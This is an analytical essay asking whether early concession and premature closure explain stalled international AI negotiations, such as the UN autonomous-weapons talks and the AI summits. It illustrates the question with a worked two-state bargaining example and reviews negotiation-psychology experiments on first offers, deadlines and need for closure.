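# Early Concession and Premature Closure in International AI Negotiations

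## The question and the bargaining terms it depends on

In international AI negotiations, governments try to agree on common rules for artificial intelligence, on matters ranging from weapons to the testing of the most capable models. These talks take place at the United Nations, in clubs of large economies such as the G7, at a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023, and in newer groupings led by the United States and China. So far they have produced many declarations and few binding rules. In November 2026, for example, states meeting in Geneva gave themselves two more years to work on a possible accord on autonomous weapons, which can attack without human control, but made no commitment to binding limits, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

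Negotiation research offers one possible explanation for why AI talks stall. In laboratory experiments, people who conceded too early tended to stop looking for deals that would have served both sides better. Diplomats may do the same and settle for the first tolerable compromise.

The remedy depends on whether this is right. If governments keep missing deals that all of them would prefer, better procedure could help, and procedure takes little effort to change. If no such deals exist, procedure will not create them. Advice to concede later would probably make things worse if given to delegations that already refuse to concede at all.

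A poor agreement is also a different outcome from no agreement, and the experiments provide evidence mainly about poor agreements. Researchers in this field usually score the deals that negotiators reach by how much more value they could have gained. Talks that end without an agreement may need a different explanation.

### Two states and two issues

Suppose two states, A and B, negotiate over inspection rights and chip supply. A wants its inspectors to enter B's data centers, where companies train and run AI models, but B would rather keep them out. B wants a guaranteed supply of advanced AI chips, which A makes and would rather hold back.

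Both issues are realistic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that agreements on such a high-stakes technology need verification, meaning a way for one party to check that another is keeping its word. They add that physical inspections of data centers can often replace technical methods that are not yet feasible. On chips, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, cite a UN panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

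Points can represent how much each government cares about an issue. A full win on inspections is worth 80 points to A and 20 to B, while a full win on chips is worth 20 to A and 80 to B. Half a win is worth half the points.

A *concession* is a change of offer that gives the other side more and oneself less on some issue. If A first demands entry to every data center and then asks for entry to only half of them, it has made a concession and loses 40 points. A party's *reservation point* is the worst deal it would accept before preferring no deal. Harvard Business School Press' *Negotiation*, a handbook for managers, calls this the reservation price and describes it as the point at which one plans to walk away. Suppose both states have a reservation point of 40. *Joint gain* is the total value of an agreement to all its parties, and researchers usually use it to judge the quality of a deal.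 Four possible deals compare as follows.

| Deal | Points for A | Points for B | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state wins half of each issue | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A wins 60% of each issue, B wins 40% | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| A wins inspections, B wins chips | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| A wins chips, B wins inspections | 20 | 20 | 40 |

When the states move from an even split to 60–40, A gains ten points and B loses ten. This is *distributive bargaining*, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. When they move from the even split to trading inspections for chips, both gain 30. Bargaining that raises the total in this way is *integrative*, and a deal that beats splitting the difference on every issue is an *integrative agreement*. The terms "distributive" and "integrative" come from the study of industrial disputes. McKersie and Walton (1991) used them in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations*,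 first published in 1965, for two of the four processes they saw in any negotiation. They based their analysis on transcripts of labor talks, according to Walsh in *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years*.

This trade is called *logrolling*, which means giving way on issues one cares about less in return for gains on issues one cares about more. To do this, a negotiator has to know the other side's priorities as well as her own, as the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School points out in *What is Logrolling?*.

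The arithmetic fits in one line. Let *x* be the share of the inspections issue that A wins, and *y* the share of the chips issue that A wins. A then gets 80*x* + 20*y*, B gets 20(1 − *x*) + 80(1 − *y*), and the joint gain is

100 + 60(*x* − *y*).

If A wins the same share of both issues, the total is 100 no matter what share the two sides settle on. It rises above 100 only when A wins a larger share of inspections than of chips.

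Calculating joint gain by adding A's points to B's assumes that a point is worth the same to both. An experimenter can arrange that by paying people for their points, but governments have no common unit. Even without this assumption, the trade is better than the even split because each state gets 80 points instead of 50, but closer comparisons might depend on it.

### How an early compromise hides the better deal

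Neither government knows the other's points when the talks begin. On the first morning A, wishing to look reasonable, offers to split both issues down the middle. This is an *early concession*, one that a party makes before the two sides have learned each other's priorities. B works out that the offer is worth 50 points, ten above its reservation point, and accepts. Both governments gain from the deal, but neither finds out that it could have had 30 points more.

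A probably did not propose the trade because it expected B to refuse. De Dreu (2014), a review of the psychology of negotiation, describes fixed-pie perception, in which people who lack information about the other side assume that it wants the same things as they do and values them in the same way. If B shared A's priorities, a deal that gave A the inspections and B the chips would be worth only 20 points to B, half of what B needs in order to sign. Under A's mistaken assumption, every deal adds up to 100 points and the even split is the fair one. De Dreu lists equality among the rules of fairness that serve as "prominent solutions", on which people converge because both sides find them reasonable. He writes that such rules save effort, but in talks on several issues they lead the parties away from deals that create value.

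Suppose instead that in the first week A refuses any deal worth less than 70 points to itself but does not mind how it reaches 70. It offers B a choice of two deals. In the first, A wins three quarters of the inspections issue and half of the chips issue. In the second, A wins seven eighths of the inspections issue and nothing on chips. Both are worth 70 to A, but the first is worth 45 to B and the second 82.5. B will therefore take the second, and A learns from that choice what B cares about. Each deal is a *package offer*, which covers several issues at once so that the states can trade one against another. If the two states had settled inspections before turning to chips, A could not have made either offer.

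A's refusal to go lower shows *resistance to yielding*, an unwillingness to reduce one's demands because of, for example, high goals or good alternatives. *Achieving Integrative Agreements* (Pruitt, 1983) lists such persistence among the conditions that favor integrative deals, provided the negotiator also cooperates in finding a solution. If A had been stubborn about the means as well as the goal, A would have been left with one offer and no new information.

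A also concedes in the trade, giving up everything on chips. But it loses only 20 points, compared with 50 in the even split, because it concedes on the issue that matters less to it. The first story goes wrong because A concedes before it can tell which issue that is, and B's acceptance then removes any reason to find out.

Everything so far depends on the low reservation points. If they rose from 40 to 60 for both states, perhaps because each had become more confident that it could manage alone, the even split would satisfy neither. No deal that gives A the same share of both issues would satisfy both states, because such deals total 100 points and the states need 120 between them. The trade would still give each state 80, well above the 60 it needs. If A and B overlooked the trade, they would reach no agreement. Early concession could hardly explain that failure, because a government that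 needs 60 points will not sign for 50, however early it is offered.

### Four outcomes that people call a stall

Commentators describe talks as "stalled" after at least four quite different outcomes, which A and B can illustrate.

- An *impasse* is a negotiation, or a phase of one, in which the parties reach no agreement. A insists on entering every data center, B refuses to open any, and the delegations leave without a text.
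- In a postponed decision, the parties agree only to go on talking. A and B cannot settle the number of inspections, so they appoint a working group and fix a meeting for two years later.
- Sometimes the parties reach an agreement and do not put it into force. Ministers sign the full trade of inspections for chips, B's parliament never ratifies it, and no inspector visits a data center.
- A *shallow agreement* asks states to do little they would not have done anyway, and it counts as a stall if nobody ever strengthens it. A and B each promise a yearly report on AI safety, which both already publish. The text provides for a review after three years, and the review changes nothing.

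Early concession may explain shallow agreements, since it leads to quick deals with little in them. It is a less natural explanation for an impasse, which is usually blamed on someone's refusal to concede. De Dreu reports that negotiators who see an offer as a loss make smaller concessions and settle less often, which suggests that deadlock comes from conceding too little. Postponement is harder to interpret. Delegations may put off a decision because nobody has conceded anything, or because "more talks" is the easy compromise that everyone can accept. Failures to ratify usually occur in domestic politics after the bargaining is over, though a parliament might well put more effort into ratifying a treaty worth 80 points than one worth 50.

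### The argument in seven premises

The claim that early concession explains why AI talks stall combines several claims, any one of which could be false while the others are true.

1. Early concession lowers joint gain between two negotiators. In the example of A and B this holds by construction. Only experiments can show whether people behave that way.
2. It does so by ending the search for alternatives. Negotiators who settle on an available solution before they have explored the alternatives commit what psychologists call *premature closure*. A rival account is that people who concede early simply aim low, and would have struck poor deals at any hour.
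3. This also holds among many parties who need consensus. Where 128 states sit at the table, one early concession may not end the search, since any of the other states can keep it going by objecting.
4. Governments concede in the same sense as laboratory negotiators. A volunteer in an experiment can drop a demand on the spot, whereas a diplomat may need new instructions, and may have opened with demands that her government never expected to win. McKersie and Walton thought the bargaining inside each side important enough to treat as a process of its own.
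5. Secrecy about capabilities does not overturn the effect. If A cannot tell how strong B's unreleased AI models are, it may read an early concession as weakness and harden its demands. And B may hesitate to reveal its priorities, as logrolling requires, if they give away what its models can do.
6. AI talks contain trades worth finding. For that, states have to rank the issues differently. The trade between A and B beats the even split by 60 points in total, which is exactly the gap between the 80 points that A puts on inspections and the 20 that B puts on them. If both put 80 on inspections, the gap would be zero and there would be nothing to find.
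7. Missing these trades is what makes the talks stall. Governments could miss every one of them and still sign something. They could also find them all and still refuse to sign, because neither trusts the other to comply.

Good evidence that early concession spoils deals between two people therefore leaves most of the argument open. It is quite possible that hasty compromise makes AI agreements worse than they need to be, while something else, such as distrust or conflicting interests, prevents the stronger agreements.

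### The main forums

Much depends on who takes part and how many of them can block a text. Many of these bodies use a *consensus rule*, under which a text passes only if no participating state objects. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, distinguish this from unanimity because a state can let a text through without agreeing with every part of it, and put its reservations on record.

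- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 states parties, is the setting for the autonomous weapons talks. It decides by consensus, and CCW's *Final report* (2025) applies the same rule to its expert group on these weapons.
- The UN General Assembly includes all 193 UN members. Its rules allow a vote when consensus fails.
- The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to the same 193 states, nearly 170 of which took part in its first session in July 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the General Assembly created it by consensus as a place to deliberate.
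- The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Its leaders issue declarations by common agreement.
- The AI summits bring together whichever states the host invites. Each state decides for itself whether to sign the final declaration.
- The Council of Europe has 46 member states, and several countries from outside Europe joined in negotiating its AI convention. The convention binds only the parties that ratify it.
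- The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, had 29 founding signatories on July 16, 2026, by the count in AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). At least five more states signed on July 31, among them Vietnam and Iran, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). It is an independent organization under its own founding agreement.
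- Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, has 24 signatories by the count of Tanner and colleagues. States join by signing a declaration that binds none of them.

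## Early concession: what negotiation experiments found

The case against early concession begins with the claim that pairs of negotiators who concede early reach agreements with lower joint gain. Many results from more than half a century of psychologists' bargaining experiments fit this claim, but few of the experiments tested it directly. Researchers usually varied what the negotiators wanted or when the first offer was made, and then scored the deals. They also found that soft bargaining makes an agreement more likely, which counts against early concession as an explanation for deadlock.

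### The dual concern model

Much of this research draws on the *dual concern model*, which Pruitt and the psychologist Jeffrey Rubin presented in 1986. The model predicts how people will handle a conflict based on how much they care about their own outcome and about the other side's.

| | Little concern for the other side | Strong concern for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong concern for oneself** | Contending: pressing the other side to give way | Problem solving: looking for a deal that satisfies both |
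| **Little concern for oneself** | Inaction: letting the matter drift | Yielding: lowering one's own demands |

De Dreu draws much the same lines when he separates problem solving from giving in, dominating and avoiding.

Yielding and problem solving both begin with goodwill toward the other side, but they differ in how a negotiator responds to a tolerable offer. Suppose state A, from the earlier example, wants B to do well. If A has no firm goal of its own, it has no reason to keep talking once B is content with the even split. If A also needs 70 points, it could demand 70% of both issues, but B would refuse the 30 points left over. Because A cares about B, it then has to look for something like the trade of inspections for chips. According to the model, friendly negotiators therefore need some resistance to yielding, or they will settle for the first comfortable compromise.

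Morton Deutsch's older theory, published in 1973, has no such condition. Deutsch expected cooperative negotiators to do better than competitive ones, whether or not they were firm. The two theories therefore differ on how well friendly but soft negotiators do, and these are the people most likely to concede early.

### Goodwill with and without resistance

In 1975, Pruitt and Lewis found that negotiators who resisted making concessions were more likely to reach integrative agreements. In 1984, Pruitt and Ben-Yoav studied where goodwill and resistance come from. They found that people who expected to deal with each other again took more interest in the other side's needs and reached higher joint gains, while those who had to answer to a constituency were less willing to yield.

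By 2000 there were enough experiments to test the two theories against each other. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) combined 28 studies that compared *prosocial* negotiators, who care about both sides' results, with egoistic ones, who care only about their own. It also sorted the studies by whether the negotiators' resistance to yielding was high, low or unknown. Prosocial negotiators were less contentious, did more problem solving and reached higher joint gains, but only where resistance was high or unknown. The dual concern model predicts this pattern, but Deutsch's theory does not.

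It is a little surprising that goodwill helped even in the studies with "unknown" resistance, where the reviewers could not tell how firm the negotiators were. Perhaps people who enter a laboratory without special instructions usually resist yielding enough for cooperation to help. If so, giving in too soon is less of a general human habit than the theory implies, and requires particular circumstances, such as low goals or a strong wish to get along.

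In one experiment that created such circumstances, pairs of strangers role-played a job negotiation in a company that the researchers described to some pairs as egalitarian and to others as hierarchical. The pairs in the egalitarian company reached less efficient deals but formed better relationships. The researchers attribute this to *relational accommodation*, in which both sides value the relationship so much that they settle for less. But they varied only the description of the company, so the claim that concessions caused the loss is an interpretation. A better relationship may also be worth having, especially for governments that will meet again next year.

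Goodwill is a greater disadvantage when only one side has it. In another pair of experiments, students represented a union or a management after reading conciliatory ("dovish") or combative ("hawkish") messages from their constituents. In the task that allowed trades, a compromise on every issue earned each side 645 points, and the best set of trades earned each side 810. Pairs with dovish constituents did better than pairs with hawkish ones, but in mixed pairs, the representative with dovish constituents came away with less. Negotiators with dovish constituents plausibly meet both conditions of the dual concern model, since they must justify the result to people who want them to cooperate. Meeting both conditions still does not protect them from a counterpart who only wants to win.

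Motives seem to matter largely because they change what people tell each other. *Social Motives in Negotiation* compared prosocial, selfish and mixed pairs in a simulated job negotiation. In all three groups, pairs with high joint gain shared more information about their priorities and were less contentious. Threats may cut off that information. In *Social motives and trust in integrative negotiation*, De Dreu, Giebels and Van De Vliert predicted that cooperative negotiators would trust each other less, and reveal less about their priorities, when they had the power to punish one another. They call the effects of that power "disruptive".

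### Early and late first offers

If good deals depend on information, a negotiator who makes an offer in the first minute may harm the deal simply by cutting the conversation short. *Good things come to those who wait* (Sinaceur et al., 2013) tested this idea by varying when the first offer came.

In their first experiment, 54 pairs of business students had 20 minutes to negotiate over a crop of red bananas that a drug company needed to fight an epidemic. The researchers advised some buyers to make an offer within the first minute and others to wait until 15 minutes had passed, and gave the rest no advice about timing. Price was the obvious issue, but the students could add any others. The deals served both sides' underlying interests better when buyers made late offers than when they made early offers or received no advice. For example, a pair might agree that the company would sell the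 finished drug back to the banana producer if the epidemic spread.

Two further experiments, with 89 and 101 pairs, used a harder case. The most a buyer can pay for a restaurant is less than the least its owner can accept, so no price alone can satisfy both. But the owner plans to sail for two years and will need work afterward, and the buyer needs managers. A lower price combined with a future job would suit them both, though nobody tells them this. The share of pairs that found such a deal was as follows:

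| | First offer in the first minute | First offer after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer makes the offer (89 pairs) | 10% | 28% |
| Seller makes the offer (101 pairs) | 16% | 34% |

Pairs with late offers also reported exchanging more information. In the 101-pair experiment, they said they spent 36% of their time discussing what each side wanted, compared with 26% for pairs with early offers. The advantage of a late offer remained when the researchers controlled for the length of the talks.

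The restaurant case closely resembles the version of the A and B example in which both states need 60 points and only the trade gives both enough. Early offers made failures more common, so a hurried start can apparently contribute to an impasse when splitting the difference is not an option. The researchers counted both talks that ended without a deal and price-only deals that broke a party's limit as failures, so their percentages do not show how often talks ended in impasse. This is still probably the best experimental support for extending the argument from poor agreements to failures to reach one.

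However, this evidence supports a related claim, about early offers rather than early concessions. Sinaceur and colleagues varied when someone made an offer and let the negotiators decide how generous it was. A buyer who opens in the first minute with an insultingly low price has made an early offer but conceded nothing. Both restaurant results also only narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance. The negotiators already knew how the talks had ended when they described their exchange of information, which may have influenced their answers. Most pairs failed even when the offer came late.

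Talking about priorities before making offers is also risky, because the other side can exploit what it learns. In two experiments reported in *The First-Mover Disadvantage*, Loschelder and colleagues (2014) found that making the first offer helped when the offer covered only issues on which the two sides' interests were opposed, but hurt when it revealed that both sides wanted the same thing on some issue. A shrewd recipient can pretend to dislike that outcome and demand something in return for accepting it.

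Package offers reduce this risk. *Multiple Equivalent Simultaneous Offers (MESOs) Reduce the Negotiator Dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) studied people who put forward several packages at once, all worth the same to themselves, as A did with its two 70-point deals. These negotiators created more value, claimed more of it, and gained a reputation for being cooperative. Other experiments suggest that people who distrust each other tend to rely on package offers, and that they can work out the other side's priorities from the offers alone. A negotiator can therefore keep a high goal without appearing hostile or explaining her interests to someone she does not trust.

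### Concessions round by round

One experiment with 88 pairs recorded what negotiators conceded and when, which experiments on motives and first offers don't show. The pairs could reach agreement on some issues without agreeing on others. The researchers encouraged some pairs to care about both sides' results and others to care only about their own. They also asked half the pairs to take the other side's perspective. In each round, they tracked logrolling concessions and *unsystematic* ones, in which people gave way on important and unimportant issues alike.

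Prosocial negotiators made more unsystematic concessions than egoistic ones, and the gap was widest in the first round. Negotiators who took the other side's perspective did no more logrolling than the rest in the first round, but they did more as the talks went on. This may be because people need to see a few offers before they can tell which issues the other side cares about.

| Pairs | Joint points in total | Points per issue |
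|---|---|---|
| Egoistic, own perspective | 251 | 26.1 |
| Prosocial, own perspective | 297 | 26.1 |
| Egoistic, other side's perspective | 296 | 26.6 |
| Prosocial, other side's perspective | 303 | 26.3 |

Among pairs who kept to their own perspective, the prosocial ones scored 46 points more in total than the egoistic ones. They did so by settling more issues, since both groups scored about the same per settled issue. In a statistical analysis, the prosocial pairs' readiness to concede accounted for their lower number of failures. Egoistic pairs who took the other side's perspective caught up by logrolling. They may also have made slightly better deals, at 26.6 points per issue, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

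These figures fit the idea that conceding without regard to priorities leads to more agreements but does not improve them. They are weaker evidence that it makes agreements worse, since the prosocial pairs' deals were no worse, issue for issue, than those of the egoistic pairs. As in the other experiments, the researchers controlled the negotiators' attitudes but only observed their concessions.

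MacMurray and Lawler (1986) did control the concessions in *Level-of-Aspiration Theory and Initial Stance in Bargaining*. Each of their 84 participants represented an imaginary nation and bargained with a seller from another over the price of iron ore. The participants believed the seller was another person, but the offers followed a program. Over the first four rounds, the seller lowered its price by a total of either $1 or $3. Some sellers made these concessions at once and then stopped, others held out and then gave way, and others moved in equal steps. From the fifth round on, the seller matched whatever the buyer did.

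The size of the seller's early concessions affected how much buyers conceded. Buyers eventually conceded an average of $2.99 to the tough seller, who came down by only $1, and $2.48 to the soft seller. In the first four rounds, however, buyers conceded more to the soft seller ($1.76) than to the tough one ($1.11), as if returning a favor. Timing had a smaller effect. A seller who conceded at once and then stopped drew larger concessions in the opening rounds than sellers who followed the other patterns ($1.71 compared with $1.30), but the difference had nearly disappeared by the end of the talks.

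This experiment tested concession timing directly and found little lasting effect on who gained. It could not have found an effect on joint gain, because the two sides bargained only over price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The table compares this experiment with the others.

| Experiments | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Could they detect a missed trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
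| Studies reviewed by De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon | Motives and, in some, resistance to yielding | Joint gain and bargaining behavior | Yes |
| Egalitarian and hierarchical companies | Description of the company | Joint gain and relationships | Yes |
| Sinaceur and colleagues | Timing of the first offer | Whether deals met underlying interests | Yes |
| 88 pairs with separate issues | Motives and perspective-taking | Joint gain, failures and concessions by round | Yes |
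| MacMurray and Lawler | Size and timing of a seller's concessions | The buyer's concessions | No |

None of these experiments both varied the timing of concessions and measured joint gain. A direct test would have one negotiator in each pair give up a fixed amount across several issues, either in the first few minutes or near the end, and compare the pairs' joint gains. Without such a test, the premise that early concession lowers joint gain is an inference. Soft goals remove the benefit of goodwill, early offers reduce the exchange of information, and early concession probably has both effects to some degree. This inference seems reasonable, but it is less secure than a direct experimental result.

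### Tough bargaining and impasses

Soft bargaining has a clearer effect on whether people agree at all. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) combined 374 results from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Negotiators who opened with ambitious offers won better terms when they reached a deal, but reached fewer deals. The effect on agreement was *g* = −0.42, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations toward fewer deals. By a common conversion, this roughly doubles the odds of failure. If 10 in 100 talks failed after a moderate opening, about 19 would fail after an ambitious one.

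That estimate comes from only 13 results in seven studies, all of them about a single price, and Petrowsky and colleagues write that their statistical method needs at least ten studies for a reliable average. They therefore ran two large experiments with a total of 2,121 participants. In one, people bargained to buy a pharmaceutical plant for which they could pay at most $25 million, and the seller opened at $21, $26, $31 or $36 million. The other concerned the sale of a café, with several issues and room for trades. In both, people who received more ambitious offers thought an impasse more likely, largely because the offers made them angry. The effect seemed somewhat smaller in the café sale, but the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers measured these expectations rather than how often talks actually failed.

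Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, studied concessions made after the opening. Participants bargained face to face with someone secretly working for the researchers, who followed a set pattern of concessions. When this person demanded much and conceded little, more talks failed. Participants walked away mainly because the terms were worse for them, and less because the other side had breached fair exchange. They became angry and concluded that the other side did not really want a deal. Three earlier experiments on the same question had only 16 to 24 people in each condition. Two found that holding back concessions caused impasses, and in the third the difference was not statistically significant.

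Real markets show the same pattern. In *Optimizing Counteroffers*, Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 26 million price negotiations on eBay, about 45% of which ended in a sale. The further a buyer's first counteroffer was below the list price, the more often the talks failed. Buyers who waited longer to make their counteroffer paid less and failed less often. The term "early concession" therefore covers two things, timing and generosity, that had different effects. Waiting may have helped eBay buyers because a seller whose item has sat unsold for weeks has reason to accept a lower offer. A follow-up experiment with 213 people also found that waiting helped buyers.

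For the argument about AI talks, the direction of these results matters more than their exact size. Conceding early is roughly the opposite of the behavior that causes impasses in experiments, so governments that did it would probably sign more agreements, but weaker ones. Mertes and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experienced negotiators often accepted deals that were worse than walking away. A delegation that concedes early may well do the same.

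Toughness can also look better or worse depending on how researchers score failed talks. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon found that the effects in their 28 studies varied with the treatment of pairs who reached no agreement. Suppose, in the example of A and B, that soft pairs always settle for the even split, worth 100 points in joint gain. Tough pairs find the trade, worth 160, in six cases out of ten and fail in the other four. If researchers leave out the failures, the tough pairs average 160. If they give each failed pair the sum of its two reservation points, 80, the average is 128. If they score a failure as zero, the average is 96, which is below the soft pairs' 100.

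If a failure counts as 80, being tough is worth the risk as long as it leads to the trade more than one time in four. If a failure counts as zero, it has to lead to the trade more than five times in eight. Whether governments should hold out for better terms therefore depends on how bad it would be to have no agreement, which they cannot learn from a bargaining experiment.

### Students, point tables and publication

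Most of the people in these experiments had little in common with diplomats. Of the 374 results that Petrowsky and colleagues collected, 366 came from laboratory experiments, classroom exercises or written scenarios, and 357 concerned people who negotiated only once. Most of the 90 studies used Western participants. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon found that results differed with the pool of participants and with whether people took part as a class exercise. The eBay traders were using their own money, and the link between ambition and impasse held for them too, but they were haggling over one price and had no government instructing them.

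Negotiations in the laboratory also seem to end in impasse less often than real ones. Mertes and colleagues attribute this to how researchers design the tasks. Instructions often imply that participants should agree, and some experiments penalize those who don't. Researchers have also often excluded the few impasses from their analysis. These experiments may therefore be better suited to measuring how good a deal is than to predicting whether negotiators will reach one.

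Publication bias has distorted some results more than others. Petrowsky and colleagues applied seven statistical checks to each of their main findings. For the claim that first offers win better terms, 14 of 21 checks indicated that studies with striking results were more likely to be published, and after correction for this bias, the advantage of moving first was no longer reliable. For impasses and damaged relationships, only 1 of 14 checks indicated the same bias. The evidence that toughness leads to impasses is thin, but it shows little sign of being inflated. De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon also found that results on motives and joint gain differed by publication status.

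The point tables are a more basic limitation. Researchers studying logrolling build a profitable trade into the task and tell each participant exactly what every outcome is worth to them. The experiment then measures how often participants find that trade. In AI talks, a delegation may not know how much its own government would give up for inspection rights, and nobody has confirmed beforehand that a profitable trade exists. If the delegation settles for an even split, an observer cannot tell from the result alone whether it missed a better deal or took the best one available.

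## Premature closure: why negotiators stop searching too soon

An even split may be a missed opportunity or the best deal available, and knowing how the negotiators reached it makes it easier to tell which. The second premise is that people who concede early do worse because they stop looking for alternatives, not just because they aim low. Experiments on deadlines, deadlocks and breaks are relevant, but most of them study the end of the search rather than its link to early concession.

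Premature closure, or settling on an available solution before exploring the alternatives, often accompanies early concession, but either can happen without the other.

Suppose A offers on the first morning to split both issues evenly, and B says it could accept that. Although A has conceded early, the two delegations keep searching for a better deal. They hold the offer as a fallback and spend a week comparing priorities. They find the trade of inspections for chips, and each gets 80 points instead of 50.

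Now suppose A refuses anything below 70 points for months, until someone drafts a text that gives A three quarters of the inspections issue and half of the chips issue. The text is worth 70 points to A and 45 to B, just above B's reservation point of 40, and both sign at once. A never lowered its demand, yet the two states missed a trade that would have given A 10 more points and B 35 more.

Stopping early can be reasonable. *Panacea or Pandora's Box?*, an article on the drawbacks of options in negotiation, notes that experts in many disciplines urge negotiators to generate a large number of them. But a longer search takes time, and delay may be harmful. Suppose each state loses 5 points if talks run another week, the even split stays on offer, and the week has a probability *p* of turning up the trade, which is worth 30 points more to each. Continuing makes sense if 30*p* is greater than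 5, which means *p* must be greater than one in six. A government that believes its interests are directly opposed to the other side's will estimate *p* as close to zero and stop.

### How a search ends

The fixed-pie assumption therefore not only makes a bad offer look fair but also removes the reason to look for a better one. It can even hide outcomes that both sides prefer. *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2003), an article in the periodical Negotiation, describes a study in which both parties wanted the same outcome on two issues. Even so, 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. Many of those who did agree on it believed that they had beaten the other side, so the assumption can evidently persist even after a result that should have disproved it.

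A negotiator who thinks there is nothing to discover needs only a reasonable way to divide what is there. An equal split works well, and appeals to anyone who wants the matter settled, because they can propose it in the first minute without knowing anything about the other side's priorities.

Psychologists call this wish *need for closure*. *Motivated Shield From Chronic Noise Environment*, a study of noise and wellbeing at work, defines it as a desire for any firm answer over uncertainty. Some people have more of it than others, and fatigue or time pressure can raise it in anyone. People with a strong need for closure tend to "seize" on early information that allows a quick judgment and then "freeze" on that judgment, ignoring what comes later. In a negotiation, the first draft that nobody rejects is this kind of early information.

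But a negotiator can also freeze on a demand. Pietrzak, Jochemczyk and colleagues (2014) point out that people with a high need for closure may set unrealistic targets, resist changing them and fail to reach an agreement. If A decides in the first week that it will accept only full access to B's data centers, and stops considering anything else, its search has ended just as early as if it had accepted the even split. Premature closure could therefore contribute to an impasse as well as to a poor agreement, whereas early concession could hardly contribute to an impasse.

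Once a deal is within reach, people are drawn to agreement itself. In *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* (2016), Tuncel and colleagues gave people a choice between two divisions of money, one of which was worse both for them and in total. About 15% of participants chose the worse division when it was labeled "Option A". About 30% chose it when it was labeled "Agreement" and the better division was labeled "Impasse", according to the Association for Psychological Science's account of the 561-person experiment, *Getting to Yes Is Easier Than Saying No*. The participants were dealing with an anonymous stranger, so they had no relationship to protect. In a separate face-to-face negotiation, a substantial share of people accepted deals worse than their best alternative.

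These results show a preference for agreement, which is closely related to the relief people may feel at having a deal, but they don't measure that relief. The preference also seems weaker in groups. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* used a property sale in which the parties' interests did not overlap and both would have done better to walk away. Teams of two or three were significantly more likely to walk away than people negotiating alone. Governments send teams, so they may be less prone to this error than the usual laboratory participant.

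### Deadlines and the closing of the mind

De Dreu tested much of this sequence in *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003). Earlier researchers had mostly studied how deadlines affect demands and concessions, while he studied how they affect thinking. In his first study, negotiators under high time pressure relied more on stereotypes about their opponent. In the second, they were less likely to revise a mistaken fixed-pie assumption during the talks, so they reached less integrative agreements. De Dreu attributed the effects on thinking to a higher need for closure.

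This is the best evidence for the mechanism because it links time pressure to a change in beliefs and then to a worse deal. It leaves some doubt about why time pressure changes beliefs. *Search for Expectancy-Inconsistent Information Reduces Uncertainty Better*, a paper on how people choose information, points out that deadlines also strain people's mental capacity. Hurried negotiators may want to stop thinking, or they may be unable to think the problem through.

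One way around this difficulty is to compare people who differ in need for closure without hurrying any of them. Pietrzak and colleagues studied 34 pairs selected for very high or very low scores on a need-for-closure questionnaire. The pairs role-played two neighbors planning a shared vegetable garden, and could gain by trading land, labor and money. On a nine-point scale, people with a low need for closure rated their own efforts to find a solution good for both sides at 7.6, compared with 6.3 for people with a high need. Yet the deals were about equally good, with low-need pairs earning a combined 50.2 points out of a possible 72 and high-need pairs earning 51.0.

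The study had few pairs, and scores varied widely within each group, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference of several points. Still, the result fits poorly with the premise, because people who said they had searched harder found no more points than the others did. Both groups left many points unclaimed.

The effect of a deadline can also depend on negotiators' motives. *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations* (Carnevale and Lawler, 1986) varied the time available and encouraged negotiators to be either individualistic or cooperative. Under high time pressure, individualistic negotiators became more competitive, kept their goals high, exchanged less information, and often reached poor deals or none. Cooperative negotiators did well with or without time pressure.

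The cooperative pairs reached high joint gains even though time pressure lowered their goals. This is surprising because, under the dual concern model, friendly negotiators with low goals should settle for too little. Perhaps a frank exchange of priorities leads people to a good trade so quickly that they don't need high goals to keep them searching. If so, low goals do harm mainly when the parties have not told each other what they care about.

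In *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation*, Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998) pooled earlier experiments and found that higher time pressure led to more concessions, cooperation and agreements. Time pressure affected negotiators' strategy more when the deadline was near and the talks were simple, and less when the opponent was tough and inflexible. AI talks are complex and often involve inflexible opponents, so a summit deadline may produce smaller concessions than these averages suggest.

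The pooled results measure how often people agree and how they behave, and are compatible with De Dreu's finding that agreements get worse. A deadline that produces more but poorer agreements would be useful to a host who needs a declaration by a set date. Third parties apparently feel the same pressure. *From the Field to the Laboratory*, by Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues, describes research in which mediators approaching a deadline stopped trying to integrate the two sides' interests and began pressing them to settle.

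### What happens after a deadlock

A deadlock might prolong a search that haste would end, because two parties who cannot agree have no workable text to settle on. In *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (2004), Harinck and De Dreu studied temporary impasses, in which negotiators get stuck but continue talking. Their experiment gave some people plenty of time and others little, and had some negotiate over interests, such as money or resources, and others over values, meaning beliefs about what is right.

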